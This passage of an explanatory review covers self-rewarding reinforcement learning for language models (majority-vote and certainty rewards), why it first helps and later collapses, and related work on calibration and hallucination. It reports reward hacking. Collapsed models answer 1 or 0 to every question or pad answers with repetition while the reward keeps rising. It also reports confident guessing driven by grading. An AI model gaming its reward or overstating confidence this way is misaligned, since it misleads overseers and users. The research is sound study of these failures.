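| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
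| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The gains were large in maths, especially for the Qwen models, but small or absent in science.

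Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on other problems. With two of the sets, training on votes did about as well as training on correct labels. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, training on votes reached about 75% of the performance that correct labels gave, and then accuracy fell.

Certainty rewards have produced similar early gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected results for Intuitor, which uses a model's self-certainty as its reward. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on two maths tests from 59.5% to 81.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 79.0%. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.2-3B (56.2% to 60.0%) and OLMo-2-7B (49.7% to 54.1%), but correct labels didn't help those models much more.

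Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest. It also wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens when the limit was 3,072. A model that does barely better on easy problems than on hard ones is probably failing for reasons other than difficulty, such as running out of space or never stating a final answer. After Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest problems, its answers to them averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right. On the hardest problems, the same kind of training raised accuracy to only 39%.

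A voting reward discourages unreadable answers even when the vote is wrong, because an answer without a readable final result can't match the majority. Training on correct labels has the same effect. In one such run by Wilson and colleagues, the share of answers with a readable result rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

But neither better formatting nor sharpening the answers to each question separately seems to explain the whole improvement. If training only sharpened the answers to each question, the trained model could never be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right more often than the original model's vote among 64 answers. The vote's accuracy also rose, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others.

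### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. tested sharpening directly by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 rounds each. The reward was a measure of certainty, the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. They then checked the answer each copy gave when it always picked the most likely next token.

The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually right, which agrees with the theory.

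The researchers then chose six problems for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. They trained the model on each one separately and tested it on two other problems. The model had been getting both test problems wrong, and it learned to get them right, even though training was reinforcing errors on the problem it practised. This evidence is limited because the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to change.

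A larger test used 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Better formatting could explain some of the improvement.

### How can wrong votes help?

Zuo and colleagues suggest that a wrong vote can still give most answers the correct reward. Suppose the right answer is 7, the majority says 5, and other samples say 2, 3 and 9. Those other samples earn 0, which is what they would have earned with an answer key. When the majority is wrong, the only incorrect rewards go to the answers that match it and to any right answers, so

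share of correct rewards = 1 − majority's share − right answer's share.

In the 40% and 35% example, only 25% of the rewards are correct. But on AIME 2024, wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. The pseudo-labels were right 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

That 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model got only 12.9% of its answers right before training. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. And when the vote is wrong, every answer that earns a 1 is wrong, even if other wrong answers correctly earn a 0.

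Wilson and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. For each problem, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the reward. It then adds the gradients from a batch of problems and updates the model once. They estimate that with at least 64 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. The overall effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction.

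If each of *B* gradients has length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, their sum has length

√(*B*(1 + (*B* − 1)ρ)).

With correct labels, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. For 256 problems, the formula gives a total length of about 41. Gradients in unrelated directions (ρ = 0) would partly cancel and add up to only 16. With ten times as many problems, the totals would be about 380 and 51. The errors caused by wrong votes had a ρ of at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward, so in a large batch they mostly cancel while the useful part of the gradients adds up.

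In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems used in the analysis. The researchers calculated that the update based on votes would still raise the chance of a right answer on 82% of those problems.

They also compared several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means that the expected update points in the same direction as one based on correct labels. Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error:

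| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some reversed to favour short answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more reversed to favour short answers | 31% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |

Random errors barely change the direction of the update, but the same number of systematic errors can ruin it. Self-certainty does slightly worse than voting here because it favours a particular kind of answer on every problem. On Qwen2.5-7B its cosine was only 0.54, yet Intuitor ended up ahead of correct labels on that model in the results above. The setups differed, but this suggests that the direction of an early update is an imperfect predictor of the final result.

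### Are the two explanations compatible?

The sharpening calculation assumes that the answers to each question can change independently of the other questions, while Wilson and colleagues study what happens when questions share one model, so both can be right. When He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, the batch contained no other problems to outweigh a wrong answer, so the model nearly always ended up with the answer it had originally preferred.

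The best test of training on votes is whether it can correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and 13 of those (20%) became right. Drawing new samples without further training would have changed about 7%. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were right before training became wrong. The votes counted only readable answers, so a drop in unreadable answers can't directly explain the result.

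Most of the benefit still looks like sharpening, meaning that the model learned to give its majority answer more often. On all 500 problems, training on majority votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from training on correct labels. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from correct labels, which raised it to 84.5%.

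These were short runs on one model. Errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so even small shared errors might matter in longer training. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception, because those errors would add up instead of cancelling. Wrong answers to maths problems tend to be scattered, so maths is an unusually favourable test of voting. A model with a settled misconception about medicine or politics could make related errors on hundreds of questions.

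### Would almost any reward have worked?

A rival explanation is that some models improve under almost any reinforcement learning. Wilson and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Another possibility is contamination. If the benchmark problems were already in the model's training text, higher scores might come from better recall rather than better reasoning.

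The gradient measurements are evidence that votes are better than random rewards. The update from votes had a cosine near 1 with the correct-label update, while the update from a random reward had a cosine near 0 at every batch size. But these measurements cover only the first change to the model after each set of answers, before the training algorithm's limits on larger changes take effect. A random reward might still help in some other way later.

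Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself also helps outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15 points on MATH-500 and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained 10. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much more, 37 points, and some of that difference may come from whatever lets Qwen models improve under unrelated rewards.

The evidence on contamination is weaker. Wilson and colleagues found only three of their 134 hardest test problems, or close matches to them, in their reinforcement learning data, and leaving those out made little difference. That doesn't show whether the model saw the problems during its original training. Shafayat and colleagues included problems from the 2025 AIME competition, which is more recent than their model, but averaged the results with those from older problems.

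A stronger test would train several kinds of model on the same questions, using rewards based on votes, random rewards or correct labels, then test them on problems written after all the models were built. If votes beat random rewards on those problems, neither contamination nor a general benefit from training could explain the difference. If the gains were mostly recall, voting would still be eliciting something the model knew, but there would be little reason to expect it to work on questions whose answers nobody has published.

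## Why does the same training later collapse?

Most of the gains from training on votes come from short runs or small sets of problems. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer, on about 17,000 maths problems from the DAPO dataset. They sampled eight answers to each problem and used an answer key only to monitor progress. At first the model did as well on three competition benchmarks as one trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, so someone who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well.

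Bad settings could have explained this, so they varied four settings for each of five label-free rewards. Nearly every combination got worse eventually. These are some of the results for voting, where one pass through the data takes about 270 steps:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 answers per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 answers per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer answers per problem | No collapse in one pass |
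| 64 small updates per batch instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Collapse about 40 steps later |

Sampling more answers makes the model collapse sooner, even though it reduces the sampling error in the vote. He and colleagues think this is because the clearer majority speeds up sharpening. Even when they combined all the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

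Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then dropped just as the voting reward jumped. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

### What collapsed models write

Each reward has a shortcut that follows from its formula. Sequence probability favours short answers because it falls with every extra token. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 200-token answer scores about 0.00004. The model that He and colleagues trained on this reward became more confident and wrote answers that were far too brief.

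Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but creates another. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token. If the model then repeats a stock phrase for 900 more tokens, at 0.01 bits each, the average falls to

(100 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.059 bits.

The solution is no better, but its entropy score has improved more than eightfold. Models trained on average entropy or average log-probability did pad their answers with repeated text. Models trained on self-certainty or voting held up longest, declining only gradually during the first pass.

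A vote counts only the final answer, so a model can take a shortcut by settling on an answer that every sample will share. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on votes. The question defines *m*/*n* as the simplest form of a nested fraction and asks for *m* + *n*. The model correctly works out that the fraction is 109/33 and that 109 + 33 = 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer.

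A single example can't show whether the model answered 0 to other questions too. But after 1,200 steps, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained ended every response with 1, and its reasoning had turned into nonsense. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it responded with only the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1.

They point out that always answering 1 is optimal under this reward. The model's answers then always agree, so it earns the full reward on every question, including those on which its honest attempts would disagree.

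For every question to end up with the same answer, training on one question has to change the model's answers to others. If training only pushed the model towards each question's own majority answer, its answers would still differ from question to question, as the majority answers do.

### Why do more problems make it worse?

He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO that ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model exploited the reward and accuracy suffered. They ran the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, but all three 512-problem runs did.

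Repetition can't be the cause. In the smallest run the model practised each problem 600 times, and in the largest just over once.

One explanation is that on a small dataset, the model's sampled answers to each problem eventually all agree. Standard training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so when all the samples agree, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 didn't cause a collapse. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can remove all that disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

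He and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from its starting point. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and roughly twice that with 512. They think small datasets lead the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, but 600 steps is a short test, given that the best settings lasted about 1,000 steps on the full dataset.

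### A push that all the problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mathematical model of the size effect. Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the policy answers plus with probability *p*. Training samples three answers and rewards the majority. The average push towards plus, which Ding calls the drift, is then

F = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

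The drift is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so training on one problem alone raises the probability of whichever answer was already more likely.

Next, Ding links the problems. Let *z*ᵢ be the log-odds of answering plus to problem *i*, with

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*.

The parameter *u*ᵢ affects only problem *i*, while *v* affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, *v* might be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. With *N* problems and a step size of η, the log-odds change at an average rate of

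(η/*N*) F(*z*ᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all the problems).

The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows as *N* grows because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term is the common push, which doesn't slow down, because every problem in every batch contributes to *v*.

If half the problems favour plus and the other half favour minus equally strongly, their pushes cancel and *v* stays put. But sampling is random, so *v* will sometimes drift slightly towards plus. That makes the plus problems a little more confident and the minus problems a little less. The next table shows how the pushes change as a result:

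| Confidence in the favoured answer | After a nudge towards plus | Push from plus problems | Push from minus problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% and 58% | +0.057 | −0.039 | +0.009 |
| 90% | 92% and 88% | +0.062 | −0.080 | −0.009 |

At 60% confidence, the nudge creates a further push in the same direction, so it grows, but at 90% it creates an opposing push, so it shrinks. The effect reverses at about 79%.

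The outcome depends on a race. If the problems sharpen past 79% quickly enough, each keeps its own answer. If there are many problems, each one sharpens slowly, and the common push has time to grow until it flips the problems on the losing side. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F₀]).

Here δ is the size of the initial nudge, F₀ is the drift at the starting confidence, and F\* = 0.0962 is the drift at the 79% boundary, where it is largest. Ding's simulations imply a value of about 2.6 for the top of the fraction. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, F₀ is 0.0576, which gives

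*N*c ≈ 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.513) ≈ 510.

The simulated threshold was 536 problems, and doubling λ would cut it to about a quarter of that. Confidence matters even more. Increasing it from 54% to 75% raised the simulated threshold from 189 problems to 8,740, and populations that started with confidence well above 79% never collapsed.

Ding chose the value of λ, so it is a coincidence that the figure of 536 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw training fail. The useful prediction is that training should fail with more problems, with less confident models, and where more of what the model learns from one problem carries over as a general bias.

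This also fits the gradient measurements of Wilson and colleagues, because a small part that the errors from wrong votes share would keep adding up while the rest cancelled out.

### Does a real network behave this way?

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly on correct labels, which brought its accuracy to between 82% and 92%, and then trained it on votes alone.

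One version of the network had no shared direction. It processed the digits twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any general bias towards plus. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. When Ding put a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network, because the rest of the network stayed the same.

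The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding estimated each network's risk of collapse from measurements taken before the vote training. The estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of the 154 conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The estimates ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but they underestimated the risk. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the common push, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason for the errors is that the theory treats the links between problems as fixed, but they change during training.

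Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. The theory is a credible explanation for why large datasets are riskier, but nobody can yet use it to work out how many problems are safe.

### Do the remedies prevent collapse or delay it?

The theory suggests preventing collapse by rewarding the model for keeping its answers evenly spread across each batch, which Ding calls a marginal-entropy bonus. The bonus has no effect while the answers are balanced, but when they all start to shift the same way, it pushes them back toward balance. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse completely. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a large enough one.

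Accuracy still fell from 82% to about chance. The network's answers were confident and evenly split between plus and minus, but they followed a rule that had nothing to do with the sums. Choosing prompts by mutual information has the same weakness. Both that method and the bonus would also do harm if the true answers were very uneven.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make agreement harder to fake by having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase every question. They then used the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. Training stayed stable on 7,500 MATH problems but still collapsed on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. Training could still collapse because a model that answers 0 to both versions of every question also passes this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems may be easier to rephrase in varied ways, though the difference in dataset size could also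 matter.

Their second method takes the labels from a slow-moving copy of the model, which they call the teacher. At each step, the teacher's parameters move about 1% of the way towards those of the model in training, and this falls to 0.01% or less by the end. Training was stable on both datasets. These are the MATH-500 scores after training on DAPO:

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
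|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| The model's own votes | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Answer key | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The slow teacher did better than ordinary voting on all three models and matched the answer key on Llama. But a teacher that follows its student can eventually develop the same faults. This teacher moves 0.01% of the way toward the student at each step, so it would need about 6,900 steps to close half the gap. The runs lasted only about 300 steps, long enough to show that the method delays collapse but too short to show that it prevents it.

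Fixing the labels before training blocks the shortcut more directly. Shafayat and colleagues stored the majority answers of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded the model for matching them. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, and the results were comparable. The stored answers differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only where the stored answer is 1.

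The drawback is that wrong labels stay wrong, however much the model improves. When Zhang and colleagues froze their teacher, the MATH-500 score fell from 80.6% to 78.0% for the 8B Qwen model and from 49.8% to 45.0% for Llama.

Another option is to leave out the problems with weak majorities. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's majorities were strongest, which they could identify without an answer key. The model trained on these problems did not collapse in three passes and did about as well as one trained with correct labels on the whole dataset. Choosing the easiest third with an answer key also worked, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same problems gave similar results.

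That subset has about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the 512 that were enough to cause collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, so the number of problems can't be the only factor. Ding's theory would explain the difference, because problems on which the model is already confident resist the common push. Three passes take roughly 1,100 steps, well past the point where accuracy peaked on the full dataset, but the researchers warn that more training could still cause collapse. The method also leaves out the problems the model finds hardest, which may be the ones developers most need help with.

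Developers can also stop training before the collapse. In the full DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and a sample of 1% of the training problems, or about 170, was enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping there avoids the worst of the damage, but it requires known correct answers for those 170 or so problems.

He and colleagues think it is better to reward answers that are easier to check than to produce. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then was prompted separately to check whether it used the right numbers and reached the target. The accuracy of these checks fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from just over 60%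 to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. Countdown is a favourable case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. For many questions in this area, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing, checking an answer may be as hard as producing it.

### Does a late collapse mean a better starting model?

Models differ greatly in how long they train before collapsing. In one comparison by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Larger models weren't more stable, as Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter relative of Llama outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

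He and colleagues propose using the time before collapse to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match those from an answer key. The match can fall that low because, when every sample gives the same wrong answer, voting gives each one a reward of 1 where an answer key would give 0.

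Among seven models from three families, trained with settings that speed up collapse, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training on correct labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted those gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in 256 attempts with its success rate in one. Finding that step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every model on correct labels.

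Seven models is a small sample. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. The measure also needs correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not. The training runs without them, but under the paper's definition of collapse, someone needs an answer key to see when the rewards stop matching it. A version without an answer key would need another sign of collapse, such as the step at which almost all the samples agree.

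Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a related pattern in training with correct labels. They trained models on only eight maths problems and recorded when the reward came within 1% of its maximum:

| Model | Steps to near-maximum reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
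| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Llama reached a high reward fastest, and what it learned carried over least to other problems. The relationship isn't exact, since the slower of the two Qwen models gained slightly less on MATH-500 than the faster one. The Llama models gave more varied answers than the Qwen models throughout training, so a lack of variety doesn't explain Llama's poor results. The Llama models differed in their reasoning, which often didn't support their answers.

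Developers can change this before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.2-3B more pretraining on maths and then fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning. It then improved on new problems in all three difficult settings where it had failed without this preparation: very little data, wrong labels, and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't help.

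## Why reward certainty at all, and what does it cost?

Models that learn from their own votes can end up certain and wrong. The idea of rewarding certainty comes from semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training examples have labels. It assumes that examples of different classes form separate clusters with few examples in between, which is often true in that setting.

### Boundaries belong in the gaps

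Suppose a classifier places film reviews on a line. Of 100 reviews, 45 lie at −1, 45 at +1 and 10 at 0. The classifier gives a review at position *x* a probability of σ(4(*x* − *b*)) of being positive, where *b* is the boundary between the classes. It is unsure about reviews close to the boundary and confident about the rest:

| Boundary | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| −1, in the middle of a cluster | 0.47 bits |
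| 0, in the gap | 0.22 bits |
| −5, beyond all the reviews | 0 bits |

Moving the boundary from a dense cluster to the gap lowers the average entropy, which can be calculated without labels. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed training classifiers this way in 2004, a method called entropy minimisation. The last row shows a degenerate solution that classifies every review as positive. In semi-supervised learning, the labelled examples rule this solution out because it misclassifies every negative one, but a method with no labels needs some other protection against it.

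Entropy minimisation also does harm where there is no gap. Suppose 60% of a group of reviews are positive and the classifier can't tell which. Giving each one a 60% chance of being positive is well calibrated and has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Raising that to 100% lowers the entropy to zero but leaves accuracy at 60%, so stated confidence now exceeds accuracy by 40 points.

### Letting a student overrule its teacher

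OpenAI used a similar idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model played the part of the human teacher. The researchers trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The danger was that the large model would copy the teacher's mistakes, so they added a term that rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. The combined loss is

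L = CE(*f*, (1 − α)*w* + α*h*).

Here *f* is the student's probability that an answer is correct, *w* is the teacher's, and *h* is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when *f* equals the target on the right. The weight α started at 0 so that the student first learned the task from its teacher, and rose to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. With α at 0.75, the target is

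0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

Without the confidence term, the target would be the teacher's 0.3, and the student would learn to agree with its teacher. But rounding the student's prediction discards how sure it was. If the cut-off is 0.5, a student that is 55% confident gets the same target of 0.825 as one that is 99% confident, so the loss reinforces the student's guesses as well as what it knows.

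The researchers set the cut-off so that exactly half the predictions in each batch rounded to 1. This stops the student from giving every example the same label, and it suited their datasets, which had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Simpler losses that pushed probabilities away from 0.5 gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

The researchers measured the share of the gap between teacher and student that training recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 90%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, training has recovered half the gap. Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student from the GPT-4 family, the confidence term raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes,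 as the researchers had hoped.

They warned that the setup might be too easy. Large models had trouble imitating the errors of small ones, but a model trained on vast amounts of human text may imitate human errors much more easily.

Later results have been mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the confidence term slightly improved GPT-2 models on a test of harmlessness. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to teach a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

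| Task | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels only | Student with confidence term | Selective method | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence term did worse than its teacher. One likely reason is that without the term the student got about a third of the questions wrong, so many of the predictions the term reinforced were mistakes. With a better teacher, which got 78.9% of the questions right, the term raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

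Lang and colleagues' selective method did best in all three rows. It trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, then uses the student's label only if that prediction is above 80%. For the other questions, it keeps the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This avoids rewarding certainty on every question, but the method needs a separate set of questions with known answers to train the student to predict what it knows.

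### Why guessing pays

Ordinary grading also rewards a kind of certainty, even when the grader has an answer key. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so the best strategy for a high score is to always guess.

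Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen someone's birthday can't work it out. To estimate how much a sample has missed, Alan Turing used the share of items that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, as those of pretrained models roughly do. A model could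 avoid these errors by declining to answer.

The second part explains why later training doesn't teach models to decline. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

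| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. The last column subtracts errors from right answers, which reverses the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much errors cost. If the developer wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* sure, each error should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. These are the average scores for answering, where declining always earns 0:

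| Required confidence | Cost of an error | Answering with a 30% chance | Answering with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple remedy for false answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the remedy. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, the remedy improved every model's score.

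The models responded to the stated penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the instructions mentioned the penalty, before any remedy was applied. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty isn't enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

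### Does grading explain the overconfidence?

Right-or-wrong grading explains why models guess better than it explains why they sound certain. A model that gives a date and adds that it is only 30% sure still earns 0.3 points on average if the grader ignores the remark. The grading therefore encourages the model to answer but doesn't require it to sound certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but lists other causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback that favours confident responses.

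Training on correctness seems to damage calibration in practice, perhaps because the reward doesn't depend on whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

They acknowledge some limits to their proposal. People rarely tell a model how serious an error would be, so a test that states this differs from ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves out useful hedges, such as giving a season instead of an exact date. And someone still has to know which answers are wrong in order to penalize them.

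### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of letting a model decline, developers can ask for an answer and a probability that it is right, then score both. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best average score by stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score is the best-known example. If *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (*q* − *a*)². For an answer with a true chance *p* of being right, the average penalty is

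*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

This works only because the outcome *a* appears in the formula. If a score depended on *q* alone, the same value of *q* would be best for every question, however likely each answer was to be right. Entropy has this problem, and so does the CCS loss, which penalises an honest 50%. Replacing the outcome with the model's majority answer would reward the model for accurately estimating how often it agrees with itself, whether or not the majority is right.

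With an answer key, a proper scoring rule can be part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

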